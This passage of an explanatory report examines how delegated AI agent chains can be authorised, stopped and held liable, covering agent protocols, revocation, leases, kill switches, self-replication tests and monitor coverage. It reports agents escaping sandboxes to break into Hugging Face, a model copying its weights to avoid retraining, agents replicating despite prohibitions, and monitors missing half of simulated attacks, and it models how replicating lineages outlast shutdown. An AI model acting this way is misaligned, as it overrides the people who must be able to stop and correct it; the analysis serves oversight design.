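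AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller states the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. This statement could only narrow the caller's existing permissions. Without that condition, a caller could claim authority it lacks, such as over customer records, and the receiving agent might accept the claim.

### IBM's protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and AGNTCY

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol also connected agents to one another. According to Ghumare, it merged into A2A in August 2025, so it no longer has separate provisions for accountability.

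The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, focuses on identity. It gives each agent an identifier that leads to a file, hosted on a web domain, that contains the agent's public keys. Two agents that have never interacted can then check each other's signatures without a shared login server. The design also allows for a separate key that works only with a person's approval, so a signature could show whether a human was involved. But C's identifier would still lead to a domain, not necessarily to a company the supplier could sue.

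AGNTCY is broader and works alongside A2A and MCP. It issues an Agent Badge, a signed statement of an agent's publisher and purpose, which can contain the agent's A2A card. Administrators can also write rules about named tools, such as "gmail_find_email", and allow a tool, deny it or require approval. The system applies the rules at each call, so a change takes effect at the next call without waiting for a token to expire. When a rule requires approval, a notification on someone's phone or other registered device shows the calling agent, the agent or tool it is trying to use and the action.

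AGNTCY illustrates what is missing with the example of an engineer who asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. The agent delegates to a specialist agent, which asks to restart the payment service. Ideally, the request would go back to the engineer, who would approve that one restart, and the specialist would receive a permission that expired with the task. AGNTCY can already issue the badges and apply the tool rules. It has not yet developed the link between its approval prompts and A2A's pause, the format of the returned permission, or the extension for naming the operation.

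### Signed permission to spend

Ghumare notes that payment authorisation runs alongside A2A, not inside it. Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with support from more than 60 companies. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has agreed to.

If the owner is present when A finds the chairs, she approves a Cart Mandate, which lists the exact items and price. If she wants A to buy while she is away, she signs an Intent Mandate in advance, which might allow A to buy chairs for up to 2,000 euros until Friday. A Payment Mandate gives the bank and the card network a summary, including whether an agent took part and whether the owner was present.

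This comes closer to a complete permission than anything in A2A, because the mandate identifies a person and contains limits and an expiry date. If A bought tables instead, the seller, the owner and the bank could compare the order with the mandate she had signed. But a mandate covers only a purchase, and D copied the customer records without buying anything, so no mandate would mention the copying. B's company would have paid C's seller on its own behalf, so the mandate for that payment would not identify the shop owner.

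Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps online shops check whether a request comes from a legitimate shopping agent. The agent signs its web request, and the shop checks the signature using the agent's public key, which it looks up in a directory of agents that Visa has approved. The signature is valid only for that shop and for a short time, and it shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

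A Visa signature therefore identifies the approved agent making the request, while an AP2 mandate shows what the customer agreed to buy, and a shop could use both. Visa's approval may matter more for accountability, since a company that wants its agent in the directory has to deal with Visa first, and Visa can later remove the agent. D would not be listed, and the supplier could refuse unlisted agents if it was willing to turn away honest ones too.

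Neither scheme decides who bears a loss. The signatures provide evidence, and the card network's rules, the contracts and the law determine who pays.

### How the protocols compare

| | MCP (July 2026) | A2A 1.0 | AGNTCY | AP2 (2025) | Visa's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller identified | If the server requires authorisation | Yes, by the method on the card | Yes, by a signed badge | Seller and user sign; agent's involvement noted | Yes, through Visa's directory |
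| Originating principal carried | To the first server only | No standard field | Proposed | Yes, for the purchase | Optional customer details |
| Scope narrowed | Token works at one server | Left to each agent | By rules on named tools; per task only proposed | Items, price and expiry | One shop, for a short time |
| Approval requested | At sign-in and when the agent needs more access | Task can pause and pass the request up | Prompt on a person's device | User signs the cart or sets limits beforehand | Outside the signed request |
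| Records kept | Trace labels; logs left to each side | Recommended | Published badges | Signed mandates | Signed requests, if the shop stores them |
| Liability assigned | No | No | No | No | No |

The columns describe what each specification provides for, but an operator can do more. For example, A's provider could log everything and contractually require its partners to do the same.

### Should a protocol define what a permission means?

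A2A's designers have a reasonable case for leaving authorisation out of the protocol. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that only the server knows which skills, data and actions a caller may use. A hospital and a furniture marketplace need different rules, and a single set written for both would probably suit neither. A2A also treats agents as ordinary business software, so a company can keep its existing login and permission systems. Simple protocols also spread faster, and Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A.

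The A2A specification requires each agent to check every request and omits only the rules for that check. *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*, from the authorisation software vendor AuthZed, warns that version 1.0 deliberately leaves out built-in authorisation, and that agents with broad permissions could leak data or impersonate others. This warning is fair but incomplete, given the required checks.

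Critics reply that no single server can supply everything a delegation chain needs. An article published by O'Reilly describes a financial assistant that has access to a customer database and asks a second agent to summarise recent transactions. The second agent then works with customer records, although no rule gave it access. The article calls such access "ghost permissions". Its author is developing the Agent Identity Protocol, one of the signed-chain proposals, and so has a solution to promote, but the example doesn't depend on that solution. Both agents could pass every check that MCP and A2A require, and the second would still have access that no rule gave it.

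DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) argues that agents have no standard way to prove on whose authority they act. It describes an extension that lets an agent that has paused a task ask for signed credentials from an independent third party. The A2A project created an experimental repository for such an extension in May 2026. AGNTCY also wants a common format, because otherwise every company will define permissions on its own.

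AGNTCY also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as an example of what happens when authority is tied to an agent instead of a task. This example is weaker because the agents escaped their isolation by exploiting a software flaw, which permissions tied to a task would not have closed. Such permissions might have limited what the agents could do with credentials they found later.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The supplier should decide whether C may read prices, as A2A's designers maintain, but a shared format should record the supplier's or owner's decision so that everyone in the chain reads it the same way. OAuth shows that making decisions and recording them can be separate. It leaves the meaning of scopes to each service, yet tokens can have a standard expiry field, and a separate standard defines how to revoke them. A2A could adopt something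 similar without setting rules about whom a hospital trusts.

It makes sense to try this out as an extension before making it compulsory. But operators who prefer not to answer for their agents can leave it out, as C's seller seems likely to do. A's provider could hire only agents whose cards list the extension, and require B's company to do the same. The card would show only that C claimed to support the extension, so somebody would still have to test whether it did.

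## Can work be stopped once it has been passed on?

A2A's pause would let the shop owner refuse D's request for customer records if the request reached her. Suppose no request reaches her, but she grows uneasy about how long the search is taking and presses "cancel" in A's app. A's provider can stop A at once. There are five ways to stop D, and each depends on different people.

| Way to stop D | How it works | Who has to cooperate |
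|---|---|---|
| Cancel message | A tells B, B tells C and C tells D | Every agent on the way, and D |
| Expiry or revocation of credentials | Services refuse D's requests | The issuer of the credential and each service that checks it |
| Lease | D's software stops it when renewals cease | The operator at every level |
| Spending cap | D's account runs out of money | Whoever holds the account |
| Shutdown of the machine | The server goes off | The hosting company or whoever rents the server |

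The cancel message is a request for D to stop. The other four take away something D needs, such as access, money or permission to run, so they can work even if D never reads its messages.

### What a cancel message obliges an agent to do

Version 1.0 of A2A has an operation named CancelTask, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for developers, describes as cancelling a task in progress. Google Cloud qualifies this in another reference page, *Method*, by telling developers to expect no more updates on a cancelled task "if supported". An agent can also decline to cancel. The protocol's error table, as reproduced by General Intelligence Systems, includes a reply for a task that is "not in a cancelable state".

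Glama's *cancel task* reproduces the code of an A2A server that gives this reply to every request to cancel a task it knows about. The code is probably a placeholder. But it writes "Cancelling task" in the server's log before rejecting the request, so an investigator who read only the log would think the server had cancelled the task.

CancelTask also applies to a single task at a single agent. The agent that does the work creates the task's identifier, so A can cancel the task it gave B but has no identifier for the task B gave C. Neither of Google Cloud's descriptions mentions sub-agents. A2A treats an agent's workings as private, so B's developers decide whether B passes the cancellation on to C.

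Suppose they built B to do so. B stops comparing chairs, reports its task as "canceled" and sends a cancel request to C. But C delivered its list an hour ago, so its task for B is already "completed", which A2A treats as a final state. C can truthfully reply that it has nothing to cancel, even though D, which C started by its own means, is still collecting records. A then tells the owner that her order is canceled. She never received updates about D, so she can't tell from the lack of them whether it is still running.

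### Withdrawing the credentials

Expiry and revocation don't need D's cooperation, because the supplier's portal rejects D's requests. Expiry also happens without anyone ordering it. Revocation can be faster, but news of it has to reach the portal. A portal that checks signed tokens without contacting the issuer will accept a revoked token until it expires. If the portal checks with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect immediately, but this brings the delays and the dependence on another company's server that Reece objected to.

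Revoking A's token may also leave D's token working. RFC 8693, the standard for exchanging one token for another, lets each implementation decide whether revoking the old token affects the new one.

Organisations often don't revoke credentials even when they should. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets, such as passwords and API keys, that the security company GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, but the reason in the title is plausible, since someone who revokes an old key may find out only afterwards which systems needed it. Sharing a key among agents makes this worse, because revoking it stops all of them.

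Theft is another reason to keep tokens short-lived. A cancel message can't reach a thief, so a stolen copy keeps working until the token expires or the issuer revokes it. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers.

Revoking access also can't take back what D has already collected. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a stored result can remain available after access to its source has ended.

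### How long could D keep going?

Suppose every token lasts 60 minutes and the owner withdraws her permission just after A receives its token. Until its token expires, each agent can use it to get a new 60-minute token for the next agent, but no agent can renew its own. The server checks that the token it receives is valid but never checks whether the owner's permission still stands.

In the worst case, each agent hands over the work just before its own token expires. A's token expires after 60 minutes, B's after 120, C's after 180 and D's after 240, so D could still be active four hours after the owner withdrew. If all four agents received their tokens in the first minute, every token would expire after about an hour. If agents could renew their own tokens on the same terms, there would be no limit.

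Now add a rule that no token may outlive the token it came from. If eᵢ is the time at which the i-th agent's token expires, then

eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ for every i.

A's token expires within 60 minutes of the withdrawal. Because attenuation also applies to time, every other token expires by then too, however long the chain is. This works only if the server stops issuing A new tokens after the withdrawal, and if services check expiry times and have accurate clocks. Long tasks become harder, because A has to renew its token every hour and the renewal has to pass down the whole chain.

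A lease, which is permission to keep running that lapses unless somebody renews it, can be faster. Suppose each agent checks in with the one above it every 30 seconds, and its operator's software stops it after three missed checks in a row. If A's last successful check came just before the owner withdrew permission, A may run for another 90 seconds. A can renew B's lease until it stops, so B may run for 90 seconds after that. C and D can each add another 90 seconds, for a total of up to six minutes.

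The last column of the table assumes that D can copy 50 records a second from the portal.

| Rule | Upper limit | D stops within | Records D could copy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh 60-minute token at each hop | Hops × token lifetime | 4 hours | 720,000 |
| No token outlives its parent | Token lifetime | 60 minutes | 180,000 |
| Leases | Hops × missed checks × interval | 6 minutes | 18,000 |

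The six-minute figure depends on every operator using leases, software outside the model enforcing them, messages arriving with no noticeable delay, and agents stopping as soon as their leases lapse. C's seller would have had to set D up this way, so leases need cooperation just as cancel messages do. But operators can agree to leases before anything goes wrong, and D stops if its lease renewals go missing, whereas it keeps running if a cancel message goes missing.

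All four agents could instead check with one server that the owner's side runs. Each would then stop within 90 seconds, however far down the chain it is. But C and D would need to reach that server, and B's company might not want its supplier in direct contact with its client's systems.

Stopping an agent only after three missed checks in a row avoids most mistaken stops. An agent that checks every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day. If 1% of them fail independently because of ordinary network trouble, stopping the agent after one missed check would cause about 29 mistaken stops a day. Waiting for three in a row would reduce that to about one a year. Real network failures tend to come in clusters, so three misses in a row would happen more often than that.

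### Cutting off the money or the machine

A spending cap can stop an agent even when nobody has noticed a problem. If C's seller put 10 euros into the account for D's server, and the server costs 50 cents an hour, D can run for at most 20 hours, which is much too long to protect the customer records. The owner's limit of 2,000 euros has no effect on D, because C's seller pays for the server with its own money. Caps work better on agents that, unlike D, pay for each use of a commercial model.

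The hosting company can shut that server down, which would stop D unless it had already copied itself elsewhere. But the owner has no contract with the host and doesn't know that D exists. The supplier is better placed, because its portal records the address the requests come from. It can send that address to the host and block C's key in the meantime. Blocking the key is probably the fastest remedy for this harm, and the supplier can do it without anyone else's help once it notices the copying.

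Large operators are building quicker ways to stop their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That would help B's company stop B but not C, because C's seller has a separate account, if it uses the product at all.

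OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor that reads the agents' reasoning now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with a lease, the agents stop unless someone decides to let them continue. OpenAI told Axios that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that it wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

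The timings above start when the owner withdraws, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, in work on the risks of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Half the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. Even after an alert, a team that took the full 30 minutes to decide and then relied on six-minute leases would need up to 36 minutes to stop the work.

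A host might also be unable or unwilling to act. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. This would build something like a lease into the hardware, so the lease wouldn't depend on D's operator. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the center thinks they need strengthening against determined attacks. It would also want every country with access to such chips to coordinate on including the mechanism.

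### When an agent has other customers

Suppose C is also collecting prices for a hotel, which hired it through another procurement agent, E. If someone shuts C down because the shop owner has changed her mind, the hotel's price collection stops too.

Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that deals with this through edge revocation. VERA treats delegation as a graph, in which each grant of authority is a line, or edge, from one party to another. When somebody withdraws a grant, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorisation to it remains valid. After the owner withdraws, A and B lose access if they were working only for her. C keeps access because the path from the hotel through E is still valid. If the owner had hired C twice, through two procurement agents, both paths would start with her, so they would presumably not count as independent.

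This rule settles whether C keeps access, but not which access it keeps. Suppose the owner's path let C read prices at the supplier's portal, and the hotel's path let it read prices at two other suppliers. C should then lose access to the portal and keep access to the other two. If the hotel's path also covers the portal, C may continue to read the same pages as before, and only its work for the owner has to stop. The portal can enforce this only if each request identifies the customer it is for.

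D is harder to stop, because only C knows which customer D was collecting for. According to Zhou and Zhang, mechanisms such as VERA depend on coordinating information about the current state of all the grants. One server could do that for a single company's agents. In the chairs example, four operators would each hold part of the graph, and C's seller may never have recorded the link from C to D.

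### Actions that can't be undone

A stop order doesn't undo a payment that has gone through, an email that somebody has read or a copy of records that D has already made. Sometimes nobody knows whether the action happened. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message whose confirmation doesn't arrive, and warn that a retry can repeat an operation that had already succeeded. If B ordered 40 chairs, received no confirmation and ordered again, the owner could cancel one order and still receive 40 chairs.

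One solution is to hold an irreversible action in a queue and check the owner's permission again just before releasing it. The hold has to last longer than a stop order takes to arrive. With the six-minute leases, B could hold every payment for ten minutes and be sure to learn first if permission had been withdrawn. With a fresh 60-minute token at each hop, D would have to hold its payments for more than four hours. A ten-minute delay is acceptable for buying chairs but not concert tickets.

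Holding doesn't help with the customer records, because D has a copy as soon as the portal responds. A limit on downloads would help more there.

In May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents. In a passage quoted by the software vendor TinyFish, they advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. In the chairs example, that might mean letting B reserve chairs but not pay for them until the owner has seen the reservation.

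### Harm from stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a job can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving the shop's stock records to a new system and deletes each old record after copying it. If it stops halfway, neither system has a complete list. Or B might be stopped after cancelling the owner's old chair order but before placing the new one.

An operator can reduce this risk by stopping the agent in stages. The operator first tells the agent to start nothing new, then gives it perhaps two minutes to finish or reverse its current step before software cuts it off. This gives a cooperative agent time to leave things tidy, while limiting the extra time an uncooperative agent has to those two minutes.

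Reversing a step also requires permission. If the owner's server revokes every credential at once, B may no longer be able to cancel the reservations it made. A safer design would leave B with a short-lived credential that allows only cancellations.

Leases carry a similar risk. If the server at the top of the chain fails, every agent below it will stop, including those in the middle of a delicate step. Operators who use leases therefore have to design each task so that it can be interrupted, which cancel messages don't strictly require.

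### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that includes advice to operators on shutting agents down. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

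Much of the advice is about preparation. Operators should build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" when they detect an incident or a near miss. The agencies set no time limit there. They also want operators to hold drills and to have a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Where possible, agents should run on infrastructure that the operator uses only once, and should communicate only through intended channels. Agents confined this way are easier to stop, because the operator knows where all of them are.

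In the response stage, the agencies list collecting evidence before shutting down the unwanted activity, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) presents these as consecutive steps. Collecting evidence first makes sense because switching off a rented server can destroy the only record of what an agent did. But if D is copying 50 records a second, a ten-minute wait for evidence exposes the records of another 30,000 customers. If the host can freeze a server and preserve its memory, the operator can stop the agent and save the evidence at the same time. After the shutdown, the operator should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

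The agencies' definition of an agent system includes sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. It fits the thousand agents that Anthropic ran better than it fits the chair example. The agencies say an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or controls its operator imposed. If C's seller imposed no policies or controls on D, it is unclear whether the copying would count. The NSA's press release about the practices (NSA, 2026) instead describes these incidents as significant actions outside the user's intent. By that description, the copying almost certainly counts, because the shop owner only wanted chairs.

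The agencies recommend that operators set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents. If the companies behind A and B had such channels, the supplier could alert them without first working out who ran D, but someone would still have to tell C's seller.

The agencies' work on who should do that is at an early stage. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May, and its 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users among matters that still need clarifying. For the chairs, somebody would have to settle whether B's company must forward a stop order to a seller it found on a marketplace, and what it must do if the seller doesn't reply.

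## When does an agent that starts sub-agents become self-replicating?

C started D without asking anyone, and nothing in the chairs example stops D from starting agents too. If D did, and the agents it started did the same, C's seller could obey a stop order promptly and still face a growing group of agents.

Starting copies is not alarming in itself. A busy website may start extra copies of its software in the evening and close them at night, and nobody calls this self-replication. The copies do a job that somebody wanted done, on machines that somebody pays for, and a setting limits how many there can be. Five questions help to show how far a group of agents has moved away from that arrangement:

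1. Does a new agent outlive the task of its parent, the agent that started it?
2. Who pays for its computing?
3. Does its operator know that it exists?
4. Can anyone end it?
5. Can it start further agents without fresh permission?

| Case | Outlives the parent's task | Who pays | Operator knows | Who can end it | Starts more without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel workers in one session | No | The user or operator | Yes | The operator, all at once | Sometimes, within set limits |
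| Scheduled agent left running | Yes | The user or operator | Yes, until people forget | The user or operator | Sometimes, within set limits |
| Agent on a server rented in its user's name | Yes | The user, perhaps unknowingly | Not always | The user, the host or the model's provider | Yes, while the account works |
| Agent that funds itself | Yes | The agent, from its earnings | Not always | The host or the model's provider | Yes, while the money lasts |
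| Agent that has copied its weights elsewhere | Yes | The agent, or the owner of a hijacked machine | Perhaps there is no operator | Whoever controls each machine, one copy at a time | Yes |

### From parallel workers to copied weights

Parallel workers normally end with the session. Some can start workers of their own, but this does little lasting harm if they all stop when the job is done.

A scheduled agent can keep running after it is no longer needed. Suppose the shop owner asks A to check chair prices every Monday, and she later buys her chairs. The check still runs each week, at her expense, until she remembers to cancel it.

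When an agent rents a server in its user's name, the operator may no longer know about every agent. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a harmless example in which a user tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server and goes to bed. She knows about the copy because she asked for it. If the agent had acted on its own initiative, she might have learned of the copy only when she got a bill. The copy could also use her account to rent another server without asking her again.

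Cancelling the user's card does not stop an agent that funds itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the threshold for this at the point where expected income covers the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They note that such an agent still depends on a particular host or account, and whoever controls that can shut the agent down however much money it has.

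An agent that copies its own weights no longer needs a model provider that could cut it off. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 443* that once open-weight models can support such agents, control through proprietary platforms "drops to zero". The owner of each machine can still switch that machine off, but that stops only the copy running there.

The cases don't have to occur in this order. An agent that takes over someone else's computer doesn't need to earn money, because the computer's owner pays for the electricity. An agent's operator can also be impossible to find even if the agent has never copied itself. In the OpenClaw case that Nguyen and colleagues examined, an agent with an invented human identity attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

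### What counts as a copy of itself?

Writers disagree about when an agent becomes self-replicating partly because they disagree about what the "self" is. *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five candidates: a single running instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage, and the whole system of model and surrounding software. The choice greatly affects how much an agent must copy to replicate. According to *Personality self-replicators*, the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. An agent can copy those files and keep using a commercial model.

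*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication much more strictly. An agent must break into another machine, copy its own weights and software there, and get the copy working.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, define self-replication as deploying a complete working replica without human supervision, but their main test looks closer to a website adding capacity in the evening. An agent ran a service on a cluster of machines and, as demand rose, could start more copies of itself to keep responses fast. Zhang and colleagues measured how often it started more copies than the task required. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a marked tendency to overshoot. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both completed the task in all ten runs, but Claude created 20 copies in total and never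 overshot, while Qwen created 66 and overshot every time.

In a variation on this test, the instructions still asked for fast responses but forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started no copies, OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in 20% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 started them in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never created more copies than the task needed, so a count of surplus copies would make it look safe even though it violated the prohibition every time. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

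*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) puts more weight on permission, focusing especially on agents that ignore quotas or spread without authorisation. Qu and colleagues instead distinguish reproduction from "mere scaling" by whether each new agent runs independently and can earn, adapt and reproduce further.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids having to define a copy by assessing "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Under this definition, a single forgotten agent could be closer to a rogue deployment than a thousand authorised copies. The definition doesn't neatly fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI had started them but didn't know what they were doing.

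It seems most useful to call a group of agents self-replicating when its members start agents that outlast the task and can themselves start more such agents without anyone's approval. Who pays for an agent, who knows about it and who can end it are separate questions, which determine whether anyone can stop the growth. D meets the first half of this definition because it outlasts C's task. It meets the second half if it can start lasting agents without approval.

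Zhu and Wang propose a control on permission. They would quarantine anything an agent acquires, including new agents, and their system could limit how many descendants are active at once. A spending cap can't limit the number of descendants, because an agent could sign up four free workers. The limit also has to cover everything under the same root permission holder, or an agent could reset the count by obtaining a new grant.

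### 781 agents and no growth

Suppose an agent starts five sub-agents, each of them starts five more, and this continues to a depth of four. Including the first agent, the total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

Starting many sub-agents to buy chairs could be expensive, but if every agent ends with the task, none are left the next day. An agent that leaves two successors running, each of which leaves two more, is a bigger problem even though it starts far fewer agents at a time.

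What matters for lasting growth is R, the average number of lasting successors that each agent leaves before it ends. A lasting successor is one that outlives the task and can leave successors of its own. If N agents start the process, the expected number in the g-th generation is N × Rᵍ. Starting from 100 agents:

| R | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all end with the task) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
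| 0.8 | 33 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 305 | 931 | 8,674 |

In Qu and colleagues' version of the same threshold, a lineage persists if new agents appear faster than defenders can remove them. The two versions match if the rates are constant. If an agent leaves a lasting successor every 10 days on average and survives for 8 days, R is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If it survives for 12.5 days, R is 1.25. In this example, defenders can therefore stop the lineage from persisting by keeping the average lifetime below 10 days, without having to find every agent.

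Chance also matters when there are few agents. If the rates are constant and the agents are independent, a line that starts from one agent with R = 1.25 still has an 80% chance (1 ÷ 1.25) of dying out. Starting with 20 agents, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This is a strong reason to act early, when a small group might die out with little intervention.

An average R below 1 can also mislead, because a faster-spreading minority may still be growing. *Personality self-replicators* warns that copies will differ, and that those better at spreading will make up more of the population. Suppose 90 agents have an R of 0.8 and 10 have an R of 1.25, and their successors inherit these values. The average is 0.845, and the total falls from 100 to about 60 after five generations, which could suggest that the problem is solving itself. By the tenth generation the total is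 back to about 103, and roughly nine in ten of the agents come from the faster group.

### Agents that try to pay their own way

Agents already handle money, but there is little evidence that they can support themselves. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, an environment in which agents reproduce and compete. They say most such systems rely on one source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them. They also cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts.

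In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that he said earned its own existence and replicated without a human. CryptoRank reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the project's reasoning and warned against removing humans from AI's feedback loops. On the project page, Wen promises "No human operator required" and adds that an agent that cannot pay stops existing. But according to an update on the same page, the project's creator had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, a hosting service. At least some of the infrastructure still depended on purchases by a person, whom a court or regulator could find.

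The blog samiopenlife, which presents itself as the work of an AI agent, gives a less flattering account. The agent reports spending 2,370 dollars and earning 50 dollars in 79 days. It looked for income in five places, and all of them failed within 40 days because of suspended accounts, rejected bids, rate limits or lack of demand. This is one unverified story and doesn't show how a better agent would do, but it suggests that ordinary platform rules can keep R down even when nobody is trying to stop self-replicating agents.

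Self-funding agents may still have someone who profits from them. Qu and colleagues describe copies that each keep their own money, copies that share a wallet with the developer, and a mixed arrangement in which each copy gives the developer part of its surplus. They expect shared and mixed wallets to come first because these pay the developer. A shared wallet also lets the developer halt the copies by withdrawing the money, which makes it harder to argue that nobody was in control.

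### What the replication tests found

Researchers have mainly tested whether models can replicate when asked, not whether they would try to on their own. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct type of threat. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) then broke replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models still failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would last.

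The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows results on its self-replication tests rising from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described such abilities as rudimentary and judged that systems of the time could not use them together over long periods in the real world.

In May, Air and colleagues tested the steps together. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke into a prepared machine and set up a working copy of a model there in 6% of attempts, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. The Claude models installed an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

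In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three more machines in succession, in three countries, within 2 hours and 41 minutes of a single instruction. In another set of runs, with a larger Qwen model, the biggest loss occurred when one agent handed the copying to a sub-agent, so delegation can also make replication less reliable.

The researchers built the machines without defences so that they would be easy to break into, and told the model which one to attack. They didn't test whether it could find suitable machines on the internet, which they consider the likely main obstacle. Finding such machines matters more than the success rate. At the third machine in a chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6% of runs, or 1.4% including refusals. Air and colleagues say each copy takes up to an hour, and cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. An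 agent that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts. Even at 1.4%, it would leave about three successors, so R would be well above one, but only if it could find 240 machines as weak as those in the test.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes simplified tests at Anthropic, designed with cheap internet-connected devices in mind. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Models small enough for such devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but to be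 hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the journalist Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems, because computer worms have spread without human help for decades and defenders have experience with them. One real difference, according to Zhou and Freeman, is that an AI replicator could work out by itself how to use unfamiliar devices.

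A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. That judgment is based on two studies from 2025 and doesn't account for either set of 2026 tests. The review's main reservation still applies to those tests, because neither set shows an AI system replicating for a long time against realistic obstacles. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the researchers also knew about the copies, supplied the machines and could end the experiment, so the copies resembled parallel workers by three of the five criteria.

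There is less evidence that models would try to self-replicate. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. METR examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

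Two leading developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version dropped that threshold. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

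## Who is legally liable when a sub-agent causes harm?

The researchers who let models copy themselves ran every machine involved, so they would have been responsible for any damage. It is less obvious who the defendant would be in the search for chairs.

Suppose C's list included a fraudulent furniture seller, and A paid it 2,000 euros on B's recommendation. The shop owner has no chairs and wants her money back. The supplier wants compensation for the 100,000 euros it spent on lawyers, security work and letters to the customers whose records D copied. The shop owner has a contract with A's provider, but the supplier has no contract with any company that ran an agent.

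Most legal writing on AI agents concerns American law. The owner's claim would probably fall under Portuguese law, or whatever law A's terms specify, so the American rules are a better guide to the problems she would face than to the outcome.

### The rule on subagents

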